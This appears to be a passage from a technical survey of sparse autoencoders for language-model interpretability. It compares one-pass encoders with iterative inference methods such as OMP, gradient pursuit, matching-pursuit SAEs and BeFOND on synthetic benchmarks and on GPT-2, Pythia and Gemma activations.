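A wet lawn illustrates the difficulty, since either rain or a sprinkler could have caused it. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely. The sprinkler then becomes less likely, although the lawn is as wet as before, because rain already accounts for the water. Statisticians call this explaining away. Similarly, in sparse inference, when two features have overlapping atoms, using one to account for the shared part of an activation reduces the need for the other.

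Vafaii and colleagues assume that each feature is independently on or off and that x equals Dz plus Gaussian noise. They show that if a feature's atom overlaps another atom without being parallel to it, then no weights w, bias b and function f, however complicated, make f(w·x + b) equal, for every x, the probability that the feature is on.

The proof for two features examines how the log-odds of feature 1, the logarithm of the probability that it is on divided by the probability that it is off, change with x. They increase fastest in the direction

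d₁ + c(x)d₂

where c(x) is the probability of feature 2 if feature 1 is on, minus its probability if feature 1 is off. When x makes it clear whether feature 2 is active, c(x) is near zero and only the direction d₁ matters. When feature 2 is in doubt, c(x) is further from zero and evidence about feature 2 matters as well. So the direction changes with x. A function of w·x can change only along w, which is fixed.

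Vafaii and colleagues assign numbers to the lawn example. Rain adds 2 to the wetness of the lawn and 3 to that of the roof, and the sprinkler adds 2 to the lawn only. Rain and the sprinkler each have a prior probability of 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.05. The table gives the probabilities when the lawn reads 2 and the roof reads either 1.5 or 3. A roof reading of 1.5 is equally likely with or without rain.

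| Method | Rain, roof at 1.5 | Sprinkler, roof at 1.5 | Rain, roof at 3 | Sprinkler, roof at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Iterative inference | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Best one-pass encoder found | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

To estimate the sprinkler's probability, the fitted encoder gives the lawn a weight of 0.94 and the roof a weight of −0.34. A wet roof therefore lowers the estimate, but at a fixed rate that is too high when the roof reading is uninformative and too low when the roof is clearly wet. Averaged over all inputs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and exact probabilities was 0.022 for the encoder and 0.009 for iterative inference. Iterative inference isn't exact either, because it treats rain and the sprinkler as independent once x is known.

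This example has only two features in two dimensions, so the rank argument doesn't apply. Without noise, an encoder could recover both features exactly by inverting D. The limit Vafaii and colleagues found comes from overlap combined with uncertainty, and doesn't require more features than dimensions.

Their proposition covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, and versions of TopK that use a fixed threshold after training. It does not cover ordinary TopK, because whether a latent is on depends on all the others. But ranking latents is a poor substitute for explaining away, since it ignores which atoms overlap. In the four-atom example, TopK with tied weights and k = 2 keeps the false latent and drops one of the two correct ones.

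Vafaii and colleagues also prove that their iterative method gives better probabilities on average than any one-pass encoder of this kind, provided that the overlap between features is weak enough relative to the noise. If all features have the same strength, this condition holds whenever that strength is less than two standard deviations of the noise. With stronger features, the iterative method may settle on one of several competing explanations, and the proof no longer applies.

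## Replacing the encoder with iterative inference

An SAE's decoder can reconstruct an activation from a code regardless of how the code was computed. A researcher can therefore keep the dictionary and replace the one-pass encoder with a slower but more accurate method. The options range from an extra encoder layer to a separate optimization for each activation.

### From an extra layer to full optimization

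The option that takes the least compute is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) encoder, which has at least one hidden layer. Each hidden unit applies a ReLU to a weighted sum of the activation's entries, and each latent applies another ReLU to a weighted sum of the hidden units. The rank argument does not apply because a latent's input is no longer a weighted sum of the activation's entries.

An encoder can also copy a few steps of an iterative solver. The ISTA update can be rearranged as

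z ← S(Ax + Bz), where A = Dᵀ/L and B = I − DᵀD/L

For two different atoms, the entry of B is minus their inner product, divided by L. When one atom is active, B therefore lowers the input to any other atom that points in a similar direction, a subtraction that a one-pass encoder lacks. ISTA may need hundreds of updates to converge. In 2010, Gregor and LeCun proposed LISTA (learned ISTA), which runs only a few updates but learns A, B and the threshold from data so that its output comes close to a full solver's code. However, a freely learned B becomes very large for a large dictionary. With 16,384 atoms it has 268 million entries, about seven times as many as a one-pass encoder for 2,304 dimensions.

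*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduced the matching-pursuit SAE (MP-SAE), which avoids this problem by using the dictionary itself as the encoder. It selects atoms one at a time, as OMP does, but never refits their coefficients. Each step only adds the chosen atom's inner product with the residual to that atom's coefficient. The dictionary is trained together with these steps and can adapt to them. For the activation (1, 1, 0) in the four-atom example, an MP-SAE's first step would give the absent feature d₃ a coefficient of 1.33, which it could correct only by selecting d₃ again. However, no step can increase the reconstruction error, and a user can change the number of steps after training, whereas a TopK SAE often does worse when k differs from its training value.

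Inference-time optimization, the option that takes the most compute, freezes a trained decoder and runs a solver on each activation. Starting the solver from the encoder's code, a form of semi-amortized inference, can save some steps. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses gradient pursuit, a variant of OMP that refits the coefficients only approximately. It needs only matrix multiplications, so it runs well on AI chips. Since finding the best code exactly is probably intractable at this scale, the paper treats gradient pursuit as a practical upper bound on what an encoder could achieve. Such experiments therefore measure the distance from the encoder to a better approximation, and the distance to the best possible code could be larger.

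Formulas from O'Neill and colleagues allow a rough comparison of how much computation each method needs. An SAE with 16,896 latents takes about 52 million arithmetic operations to encode and reconstruct one of GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations. Using an MLP encoder with 8,448 hidden units raises this to 324 million. Each step of inference-time optimization takes about as many operations as a full pass through the SAE, so 100 steps take 5.2 billion.

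### Synthetic data with 16 features

O'Neill and colleagues tested these options on 16 features in eight dimensions, with exactly three active in each sample. They gave the methods different amounts of information and scored the inferred codes by MCC.

They first trained encoders directly on the true codes, so a poor dictionary could not explain any errors. An MLP with 1,024 hidden units had an MCC about 0.1 higher than the SAE, but the MLPs still reached only about 0.6. Adding a hidden layer therefore left much of the problem unsolved.

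They repeated this test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions, 20 active features and 500,000 samples. The MLPs' lead was slightly larger than before, and MLPs of every width overtook the SAE after about the same total computation. They did not test inference-time optimization or dictionary learning at this scale, so the larger run supports only the claim about encoders.

When O'Neill and colleagues supplied the true dictionary but not the codes, the MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE. Inference-time optimization, starting from the SAE's codes, did best. However, the SAE and the MLPs minimized only reconstruction error, while the optimizer's objective also had an L1 penalty. Reconstruction error alone does not favor sparse codes, so some of the optimizer's lead may come from its objective.

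In the last setting, the realistic one, each method also had to learn the dictionary. With 1,024 training samples, full sparse coding inferred codes with an MCC more than 10% higher than any other method's. Sparse coding and the MLPs also learned dictionaries about 10% closer to the true one than the SAE's. Inference-time optimization had been the best method when given the true dictionary, but with the dictionary the SAE had learned, it gave about the same MCC as the SAE's encoder.

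Sparse coding outperformed the SAE across nearly all the combinations that O'Neill and colleagues tried of the numbers of features, dimensions and active features. Its advantage was larger where compressed sensing theory predicts that the codes are recoverable. MLPs and SAEs performed roughly equally, though MLPs did slightly better as the number of dimensions grew.

O'Neill and colleagues also generated data in which a few features were common and most were rare. This made inference easier, raising the best MCC with the true dictionary from about 0.75 to 0.85. Learning became harder, however. When the methods had to learn the dictionary, scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6, and sparse coding's lead shrank.

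These experiments probably understate what sparse coding can do. The main implementation optimized codes and dictionary together by simple gradient descent, which left many coefficients small but nonzero. When O'Neill and colleagues replaced it with least-angle regression, a standard algorithm for solving the Lasso, both the codes and the dictionary improved considerably. They also did not use matching pursuit for inference-time optimization, which might have scored higher with it. Other choices may have favored sparse coding. The experiments included no TopK or JumpReLU encoders, and every sample had the same number of active features, with no correlations between features. The compute comparisons are also rough, because the formulas for training compute do not count every method's work over the same number of samples.

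### Three encoders on GPT-2

To test on a real network, O'Neill and colleagues trained three models with 16,896 latents each on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 small, using 406 million tokens of web text. The first was an ordinary SAE with a ReLU, and the second had an MLP encoder. The third used the locally competitive algorithm, a form of sparse coding in which active latents inhibit others in proportion to the overlap between their atoms. It ran 100 inference steps per batch.

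The interpretability evaluation covered 500 randomly chosen latents from each model. One copy of GPT-4o described each latent, and a second copy used the description to judge which new examples would activate it. The F1 score combines the share of the second copy's positive answers that were right with the share of activating examples that it found.

| Model | Normalized squared error | L0 | Dead latents | Median F1 |
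|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP encoder | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding | 0.070 | 18.6, ignoring values below 0.00001 | 0% | about 0.6 |

The MLP encoder did better than the SAE on error, sparsity and interpretability, despite having twice as many dead latents. This is evidence that a more powerful encoder need not produce latents that people cannot understand, but it is weaker evidence that the latents are true features.

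The sparse coding result is hard to interpret. Sparse coding had a higher error than the SAE but used about half as many latents, so the two are not at comparable points on the trade-off between error and L0. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they had not optimized their sparse coding implementation for this scale, and they think it was less interpretable than the MLP probably because it was poorly trained. They have no explanation for the MLP's advantage over the SAE.

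The scores also need cautious interpretation. The test used at least five activating and five non-activating examples for each latent. If the two kinds are equally common, a judge that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the medians for the SAE and sparse coding. O'Neill and colleagues also based their descriptions on the examples that activated each latent most strongly, and they note that a latent may behave differently when weakly active.

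### The gap on trained SAEs

The three GPT-2 models each learned their own dictionary, so their scores do not isolate the effect of inference. Other experiments freeze the decoder of a trained SAE and compare the SAE's encoder with a solver.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit in two designs, an ordinary ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty and their gated SAE. The gated encoder computes separately whether a latent is active and how strong it is, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first computation. With the weight sharing they used between the two parts, the gated encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder. They restricted gradient pursuit to non-negative coefficients and measured how well the language model worked when the reconstructions replaced its activations. Gradient pursuit improved on both encoders, but by much less for the gated SAE.

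Part of the ordinary SAE's gap comes from shrinkage, because the L1 penalty makes active latents too weak. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether this was the whole explanation by learning a new scale and offset for each latent while keeping the directions fixed. This removed the shrinkage, but the remaining gap was still larger than the gated SAE's. A better encoder can therefore close some of the amortization gap without iteration.

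They also found that the best dictionary for a given L0 was often one trained at a much higher L0. For reconstructions with 10 active latents, a dictionary from an SAE trained with about 100 active latents did better than one from an SAE trained with about 10. This fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that too low an L0 during training makes latents mix features. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest a more mundane possibility, that ordinary SAEs have many very weakly active latents, which inflate their L0.

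The gain was small on larger and more recent SAEs. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) applied gradient pursuit to Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs. It used dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with an L0 of about 60, and allowed the solver the same number of latents for each activation as the encoder had used. Unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5%, though the paper does not specify whether this is a share of the unexplained variance or of the total.

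Engels and colleagues also split the SAE's error vector into linear error, which is the part predicted by the best linear map from the activation, and nonlinear error, which is the rest. The linear map explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. At the middle layers they studied, the nonlinear error stayed about the same as SAEs grew wider at fixed L0. Gradient pursuit also left it almost unchanged.

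They suggest that gradient pursuit mainly fixes simple errors such as shrinkage, since Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. But a shorter reconstruction doesn't by itself indicate shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that any imperfect reconstruction with the best overall scale is shorter than the original on average. If its squared error were 19% of the activation's squared length, it would be about 10% shorter without any shrinkage.

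The nonlinear error does not seem to consist mainly of features that a wider SAE would find. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. The nonlinear error still matters for the language model's performance, since adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

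### Orthogonal matching pursuit and its cost

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reports much larger gains from OMP. An expander SAE is a TopK SAE with tied weights. To save storage, each atom can be nonzero in only d of the m dimensions, which are chosen at random before training. On activations from Pythia-70M, with 512 dimensions and 64 of 4,096 latents active, OMP reduced the reconstruction error by 15 to 25% across the dictionaries tested. For an SAE without the restriction, the error fell by 21%, from 0.343 to 0.270 of the activation's length.

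The improvement came with encoding that was nearly 11,000 times slower. On one graphics card, the ordinary SAE's encoder processed about 2.2 million tokens a second, while OMP processed 207. At these speeds, encoding the 406 million tokens of the GPT-2 experiment would take three minutes with the encoder and about 23 days with OMP. From the number of arithmetic operations alone, we would expect a factor closer to 64, one for each atom that OMP selects. But the steps for each activation must run one after another, and each includes a refit, so OMP makes poor use of hardware designed for large parallel calculations.

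Expander dictionaries make OMP faster because each inner product involves only d numbers. Selecting several atoms before each refit also saves time. The table gives results for d = 7, with all methods run on the same graphics card.

| Method | Error as a share of the activation's length | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder | 0.570 | 1,800,000 |
| All 64 atoms at once, then one refit | 0.546 | 689,000 |
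| 16 atoms at a time | 0.489 | 215,000 |
| 4 atoms at a time | 0.465 | 54,000 |
| 1 atom at a time | 0.458 | 13,000 |

Selecting all 64 atoms at once is close to what the encoder does, and about 82% of the atoms the two methods choose are the same. The main difference is that the refit gives better coefficients, which accounts for about a fifth of OMP's improvement. The rest comes from choosing later atoms after subtracting what the earlier ones explain. Selecting four atoms at a time keeps about 94% of the improvement and runs four times as fast as selecting one at a time.

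### Why the measured gaps differ

Engels and colleagues report unexplained variance, which depends on squared error, whereas Mendoza-Smith reports the length of the error vector. A 15 to 25% reduction in length is roughly a 28 to 44% reduction in squared error, so converting to the same units makes the disagreement larger.

Interference is probably one reason, since it affects the one-pass encoder much more in the smaller model. Mendoza-Smith's Pythia SAEs use k = 64 active latents in m = 512 dimensions, while Gemma Scope's use about 60 in 3,584. If the atoms pointed in random directions and all active features had strength 1, the typical false contribution to a latent would be about √(k/m), which is 0.35 for the Pythia SAEs and 0.13 for Gemma Scope's.

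Mendoza-Smith also trained on only 200,000 tokens, compared with billions for Gemma Scope, so part of the gap on Pythia may come from undertrained encoders. More training could reduce that part of the gap without changing the architecture.

The solvers also differed in how they fit coefficients. OMP refits them exactly and allows negative values, while gradient pursuit refits them approximately, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues restricted it to non-negative values. Negative coefficients allow a closer fit than an encoder that returns only non-negative codes could ever match. No experiment so far has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

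A lower reconstruction error also doesn't show that a solver has chosen the right atoms. In the four-atom example, OMP reconstructs the signal perfectly from the wrong atoms.

### Whether better codes are more useful

Mendoza-Smith tested how well a language model works on the reconstructions, using a scale where 1 is the original model's performance and 0 is its performance with the activations set to zero. For dictionaries with d = 7, replacing the encoder of an expander SAE with OMP raised the score from 0.828 to 0.901 on Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.608 to 0.726 on Llama-3.2-1B. With d = 102, the gains were only 0.014 and 0.040.

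The gains were smaller still, at most 0.007, for ordinary SAEs with 240 or 816 latents. The activations have 2,048 dimensions, so these dictionaries have fewer atoms than dimensions. Their atoms need not overlap, and an encoder could in principle recover every code by inverting the dictionary. Small gains are therefore expected from the rank argument.

Costa and colleagues tested whether iterative inference helps an SAE learn hierarchical features. They generated data from a tree of concepts in which directions at different levels were orthogonal, but directions at the same level could overlap. They varied the overlap and checked whether the learned atoms had the same pattern of inner products as the true ones. Only the MP-SAE preserved the structure both within and between levels. The one-pass SAEs that failed included one whose training objective encourages a hierarchy. Costa and colleagues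 also report that on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the MP-SAE found features shared between the two kinds of input, which one-pass encoders missed.

However, better inference does not remove the incentive for absorption. In the earlier example with dogs and labradors, the true dictionary needs two steps of matching pursuit to reconstruct a labrador, while the dictionary with absorption needs one. If an MP-SAE takes two steps for every activation, both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly. If it takes only one, the dictionary with absorption has lower reconstruction error. The number of steps may therefore matter as much as how the encoder chooses atoms.

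Vafaii and colleagues describe earlier results on using iterative inference to find known concepts in language models as mixed, citing Chanin (2025) and Sun and colleagues (2026). Their iterative model, BeFOND, detected concepts in Gemma-2-2B better than the one-pass SAEs they tested, but it also learns its dictionary by a different rule, so iterative inference alone may not explain the improvement.

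## Tests of feature recovery on synthetic data

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can measure recovery directly only on activations they generate from features they choose. They can then compare the learned atoms with the true directions, and the active latents with the active features, to see whether the dictionary or the inference failed.

With synthetic data, researchers can also run an oracle, a method that receives the true dictionary and only has to infer the codes. If the oracle succeeds where an SAE fails, the activations contained enough information to recover the codes, and the SAE's error came from a poor dictionary, poor inference or both.

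### Combinations missing from the training data

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on features they had seen in training, but in new combinations. Each activation mixed a few features, usually ten, with random directions and strengths between 0 and 1. Feature 1 appeared only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half in the test. Similarly, an SAE might learn a deception feature from texts about politics and then have to detect it in a text about chemistry.

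Three features at 120° to one another in a plane show why this is difficult. Let feature 1 point along (1, 0) and feature 2 along (−0.5, 0.87), and suppose that in the training data feature 2 occurs with each of the others, but features 1 and 3 never occur together. The weighted sum x₁ + 0.58x₂ equals the strength of feature 1 whenever feature 3 is off. Feature 3 lowers the sum by its own strength, but this causes no missed detections in training because feature 1 is always off when feature 3 is on. If feature 1 later occurs with strength 0.8 alongside feature 3 with strength 0.5, the sum is only 0.3, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 misses feature 1. The activation still determines both strengths, because only one non-negative code with at most two active features fits it.

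A more flexible encoder doesn't necessarily help. In a similar example with three features in two dimensions, Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a hidden layer of 256 units to the encoder. Its codes became almost perfect for the combinations in the training data, but for the missing combination it still returned codes for combinations it had seen. An iterative solver with the right dictionary doesn't have this problem, because it never learns which features usually occur together.

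### Recovery with up to 10,000 features

The main experiment used between 50 and 10,000 features, ten active features per activation and 5,000 training activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues computed MCC on each method's codes and trained a simple classifier on the same codes to predict whether the strength of feature 1 was above 0.5.

The oracle ran FISTA with the true dictionary. Its MCC was at least 0.95 at every size, and its classifier was about 97% accurate on the new combinations. In a separate test with n features (50 to 200), k of them active at a time, the oracle began to succeed at about 2k ln(n/k) dimensions. This is the favorable end of the range given earlier for random dictionaries.

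Classical dictionary learning, which alternated between FISTA and dictionary updates, did well up to about 500 features. Its classifier was 92% accurate on the new combinations, compared with 83% for a linear method using the raw activations. At 10,000 features, its MCC fell to about 0.3. It may have learned very little at that size, because even a random dictionary gave an MCC of 0.30 at 100 features. The MCC was about equally low for familiar and new combinations, so the new combinations did not cause the low score.

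SAEs scored lower on the new combinations than on familiar ones, and their codes gave no consistent advantage over raw activations. More training data did not help them much. With 100 features, classical dictionary learning improved from an MCC of about 0.5 with 100 training activations to about 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs leveled off at 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000 activations, and the JumpReLU SAE dropped from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

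The paper's conclusion gives the oracle's MCC as at least 0.83 instead of the 0.95 in these results, and the limit for classical dictionary learning as 1,000 features instead of 500. Neither difference changes the overall pattern, but the oracle's lowest MCC is unclear.

### Why learning failed at the largest sizes

The failure at 10,000 features could come from too little data, poor optimization or the inherent difficulty of the problem. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

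Lack of data alone could explain poor learning when there are many features. With 5,000 activations and ten active features in each, a feature appears about 100 times if there are 500 features, but only about five times if there are 10,000. In the test with 100 features, learning worked well when each feature appeared about 100 times and poorly when each appeared about ten times. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the amount of data only with 100 features.

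A dictionary with 5,000 or more atoms can also contain a copy of every training activation, scaled to length 1. Each code then has one active latent instead of ten, and its L1 norm is no higher than the true code's. So with 5,000 or 10,000 features, the true dictionary does not have the lowest loss, and even a perfect optimizer could return the wrong one.

Optimization may also have failed, since learning needed many more rounds of updates as the number of features grew. Training from the true dictionary on much more data would help separate the explanations. If the true dictionary then had a lower loss than the one ordinary training found, optimization would have failed. Even that would not prove the problem is inherently hard, since another algorithm might succeed.

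### Replacing the encoder of a finished SAE

To find out whether the encoder or the dictionary was failing, Barin-Pacela and colleagues inferred codes for trained SAEs with the SAE's own encoder, FISTA starting from zero, and FISTA starting from the encoder's code, keeping the dictionary fixed. For most SAEs, all three methods had an MCC between about 0.15 and 0.4, while classical dictionary learning reached 0.75 to 0.95 at the sizes where it worked. The two versions of FISTA should agree, because the L1 problem is convex and both ran long enough to converge.

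With 5,000 features, both SAEs and classical dictionary learning learned poor atoms. The average inner product between a learned atom and its matched true direction was only about 0.2 to 0.35. The ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents when ten features were active, and fewer than 1% of those latents were correct. The TopK SAE activated about the right number, but only 3% were correct. The conference abstract of *Stop Probing, Start Coding* therefore calls the failure "a dictionary learning challenge, not an amortisation problem".

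The TopK SAE at 100 features is an exception, because most of its error came from inference. Its atoms had an average inner product of 0.93 with the true directions, but only 49% of its active latents were correct. FISTA on this dictionary had an MCC of about 0.87 on the new combinations, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for TopK's own codes in the test with varying amounts of data.

The sparsity penalty also affected the comparison. Most FISTA runs used a weight of 0.1, but with a weight of about 0.5, FISTA raised the MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 on some SAE dictionaries with 5,000 features. Better inference therefore helped somewhat, although the MCC was still far below the oracle's.

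The SAEs were trained with a much smaller penalty weight of 0.0001. With 100 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs used about 90 latents for each activation, although only ten features were active. Better-tuned SAEs might have learned better dictionaries, because the wrong L0 can make latents mix features. The gap between these SAEs and classical dictionary learning may therefore come partly from the choice of penalty, not only from how each method infers codes.

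### Probing two language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested their methods on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They didn't know the true features of these activations, so they could only measure how well a classifier worked on each method's codes. They averaged its accuracy over eight text-classification datasets, which included news topics, product reviews and programming languages.

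| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M, 2,048 latents | Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Codes from classical dictionary learning | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| Codes from an SAE (TopK for Gemma) | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, classical dictionary learning beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and beat the raw activations on six. Its average lead over the raw activations was 0.17 points for both models, or fewer than two texts in 1,000.

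These results show that iterative inference is practical with 16,384 latents, but they do not show whether the SAE did worse because of its dictionary or its inference, since the two methods differed in both. They also provide little evidence about new combinations of features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text.

A corrigendum to the Gemma results replaced standard deviations with standard errors, added the missing errors for raw activations and corrected the highlighting. It did not change the paper's claims. The caption for the Pythia results still labels them as Gemma results.

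### A larger and more realistic benchmark

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests SAEs with far more data and with features more like a language model's. The benchmark has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 features active at once. The most common feature is active in about 40% of activations and the rarest in about 0.05%, so even the rarest appears about 100,000 times in the recommended 200 million training activations.

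About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A specific feature, such as one for labradors, can be active only when its more general parent is active, and its strength rises and falls with its parent's. Two features with the same parent are never active together. Features across the whole dictionary also have weak random correlations.

The benchmark scores several parts of the result separately:

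- Explained variance measures reconstruction.
- MCC compares atoms with true directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues computed it on codes, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable.
- F1 measures how well each latent detects the feature it matches best.
- Uniqueness measures how many different features the latents match, relative to the number of latents.
- The benchmark also records L0 and the number of dead latents.

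Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they expect a language model to have more features than any SAE has latents. MCC then averages over 4,096 matched pairs, so an SAE could score 1 and still miss the other 12,288 features. A high score would therefore not support a claim that the SAE has found every feature.

They trained five types of SAE with an L0 between 15 and 45. The Matryoshka SAE did best, with the highest MCC and an F1 of up to about 0.88, despite poor reconstruction. Its training requires the first 128, 512 and 2,048 latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, as well as all 4,096 together, which encourages the early latents to represent general concepts. JumpReLU and BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average L0 across a batch, had similar, middling scores on MCC, F1 and explained variance. The matching-pursuit SAE had the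 highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1.

No SAE was a near-perfect detector. Raising L0 helped latents find more of their features' occurrences but also caused more false activations. Linear classifiers trained on the true labels did much better, with an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A JumpReLU latent can detect a feature the same way these classifiers do, by computing a weighted sum of the activation's entries and applying a threshold. A one-pass encoder with the right weights could therefore detect the common features very well. Most of the SAEs' shortfall on these features probably comes from how the SAEs learn rather than from the limits of a single pass.

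The dictionary can also improve while the codes get worse. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature activations vary more in strength, MCC rose for every type of SAE while F1 fell. They suggest that strong activations make a feature's direction easier to learn, while weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference.

### Better reconstruction from the wrong features

Results for the matching-pursuit SAE are a reason not to assume that iterative inference always leads to a better dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of features the same, which increased the overlap between features. Explained variance fell for the other SAEs but rose for the matching-pursuit SAE, even though its MCC and F1 fell.

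They attribute this to matching pursuit using the overlap to fit each activation more closely without learning the true features. An ordinary SAE's encoder is less flexible, which may reduce this overfitting. Costa and colleagues' more favorable results came from data in which features at different levels of a hierarchy were orthogonal, whereas in SynthSAEBench a general feature and a specific one can overlap.

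The benchmark is meant as a minimum requirement. Its features are linear directions, as SAEs assume, so an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. Success on the benchmark would not guarantee success on a language model because, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, nobody knows how strongly a language model's features are correlated, and some features may not be single directions.

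### Learning rare features at the same speed

Vafaii and colleagues designed BeFOND, the iterative model mentioned earlier, to improve both inference and dictionary learning. It has no encoder and treats every feature as either on or off. For each latent, it stores the estimated probability that the feature is on. An atom's length can vary because it has to represent how strong the feature is when active.

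In a simplified form, one inference step computes the log-odds of latent i as

uᵢ = prior log-odds + dᵢ · x − ½‖dᵢ‖² − Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ) rⱼ

where rⱼ is the current probability of latent j and the sum runs over all the other latents. The last term does the explaining away that a one-pass encoder cannot: a likely latent with a similar atom lowers the log-odds of latent i. BeFOND then converts the log-odds to probabilities and repeats the step. It uses each new estimate as the prior for the next one, so the same evidence counts several times, and the final values are not strictly probabilities given the activation.

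After inferring the codes, BeFOND updates the dictionary. Ordinary gradient descent averages the update over all the activations in a batch, including those where a latent is off, so atoms for rare features move slowly. If two atoms have the same error but their features are active 40% and 0.05% of the time, the atom for the rarer feature moves 800 times more slowly. BeFOND corrects for this by multiplying the update by the inverse of a matrix that contains the expected activity of each latent and each pair of latents.

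Vafaii and colleagues prove that the error in every atom then shrinks at the same rate if the codes stay fixed and the expected activity matches the inferred activity. Adam, the optimizer that most SAEs use, only partly corrects the difference in rates. If frequencies follow a power law, Adam reduces the lower bound on the ratio of the fastest rate to the slowest only to the square root of that bound.

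Rare features still provide less data than common ones. In a batch of 2,048 activations, a feature with a frequency of 0.05% appears about once, so a large update to its atom may depend on a single example.

### BeFOND's results

Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on a variant of SynthSAEBench. With 4,096 latents, it had no dead latents and the highest MCC at all six dimension settings, which ranged from 256 to 1,536. Its score fell only slightly as features overlapped more. When the number of dimensions dropped from 768 to 256, MCC fell from about 0.72 to 0.49 for BatchTopK and from about 0.74 to 0.56 for JumpReLU.

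In another test, the model had 16,384 latents, one for each true feature. BeFOND again had the best MCC and F1, including on the rarest quarter of the features.

However, the data may have suited BeFOND. Most features in SynthSAEBench have a typical strength of 4 to 5 when active and vary little around it, so treating them as on or off is a good approximation. Vafaii and colleagues also turned off the rule that scales a specific feature's strength with its parent's, which removed another source of variation. Features whose strength varies widely would be a harder test.

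On Gemma-2-2B, they used two measures. The first was the accuracy of a classifier that could use only one latent, averaged over 113 tasks. The second was RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether changing latents can alter one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without altering others. The table gives the results for 524,288 latents.

| Method | Training tokens | Accuracy with one latent | RAVEL |
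|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Best one-pass SAE trained on the same number of tokens | 50 million | 0.774 (Matryoshka) | 0.748 (BatchTopK) |
| Gemma Scope (JumpReLU) | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |
| Iterative inference with a dictionary trained by Adam | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |

When the classifier could use only one latent, BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's accuracy after only about 6 million tokens. Widening the dictionary from 16,384 to 524,288 latents raised BeFOND's accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 for BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The methods' accuracies were closer when the classifier could use five latents. Gemma Scope used different preprocessing, so the number of tokens isn't the only difference between it and BeFOND.

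Iterative inference alone was not enough to outperform the one-pass SAEs. The method in the last row of the table also inferred a separate code for each activation, but it did worse than those SAEs on both measures.

### How inference errors affect the dictionary

Replacing the encoder of a trained SAE tests whether better inference can make up for flaws in the learned dictionary. It can't show which dictionary the SAE would have learned with better inference from the start. During training, the codes determine which atoms each activation updates. If the encoder repeatedly activates the wrong latent, training pulls that latent's atom towards a feature it should not represent, so the inference error leads to an error in the dictionary.

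One of BeFOND's ablations (experiments that remove part of a model) supports this explanation. Vafaii and colleagues trained versions that handled the overlap between latents differently, with the same learning rate and the same limits on the atoms. With 4,096 latents in 256 dimensions, the version with no interaction between latents had an MCC of 0.28. When latents could suppress but not reinforce one another, the MCC rose to 0.69. MCC here measures the atoms, so a change to inference alone greatly improved the dictionary. When latents could only reinforce one another, almost all became active and the MCC stayed at 0.28. These runs used a single random seed.

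Another ablation changed the update rules. With 16,384 latents, the full method reached an MCC of 0.50 after 1,000 updates. Two versions with ordinary gradient updates to the dictionary scored lower even after 100,000. One of them kept BeFOND's inference rule, which suggests that the dictionary update matters too. But Vafaii and colleagues tuned each version separately, so the versions also differed in learning rate and other settings.

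Barin-Pacela and colleagues' results fit this account. Their classical method used iterative inference throughout training, and with 100 features it learned a much better dictionary than most of the SAEs. Most of the error in a finished SAE may well be in its dictionary, but the quality of that dictionary depends partly on the inference used to learn it. A better solver will do little for a finished SAE with poor atoms, but it may help a lot in training a new one. Because of the extra inference, BeFOND takes about 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

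## What can be checked on real language models

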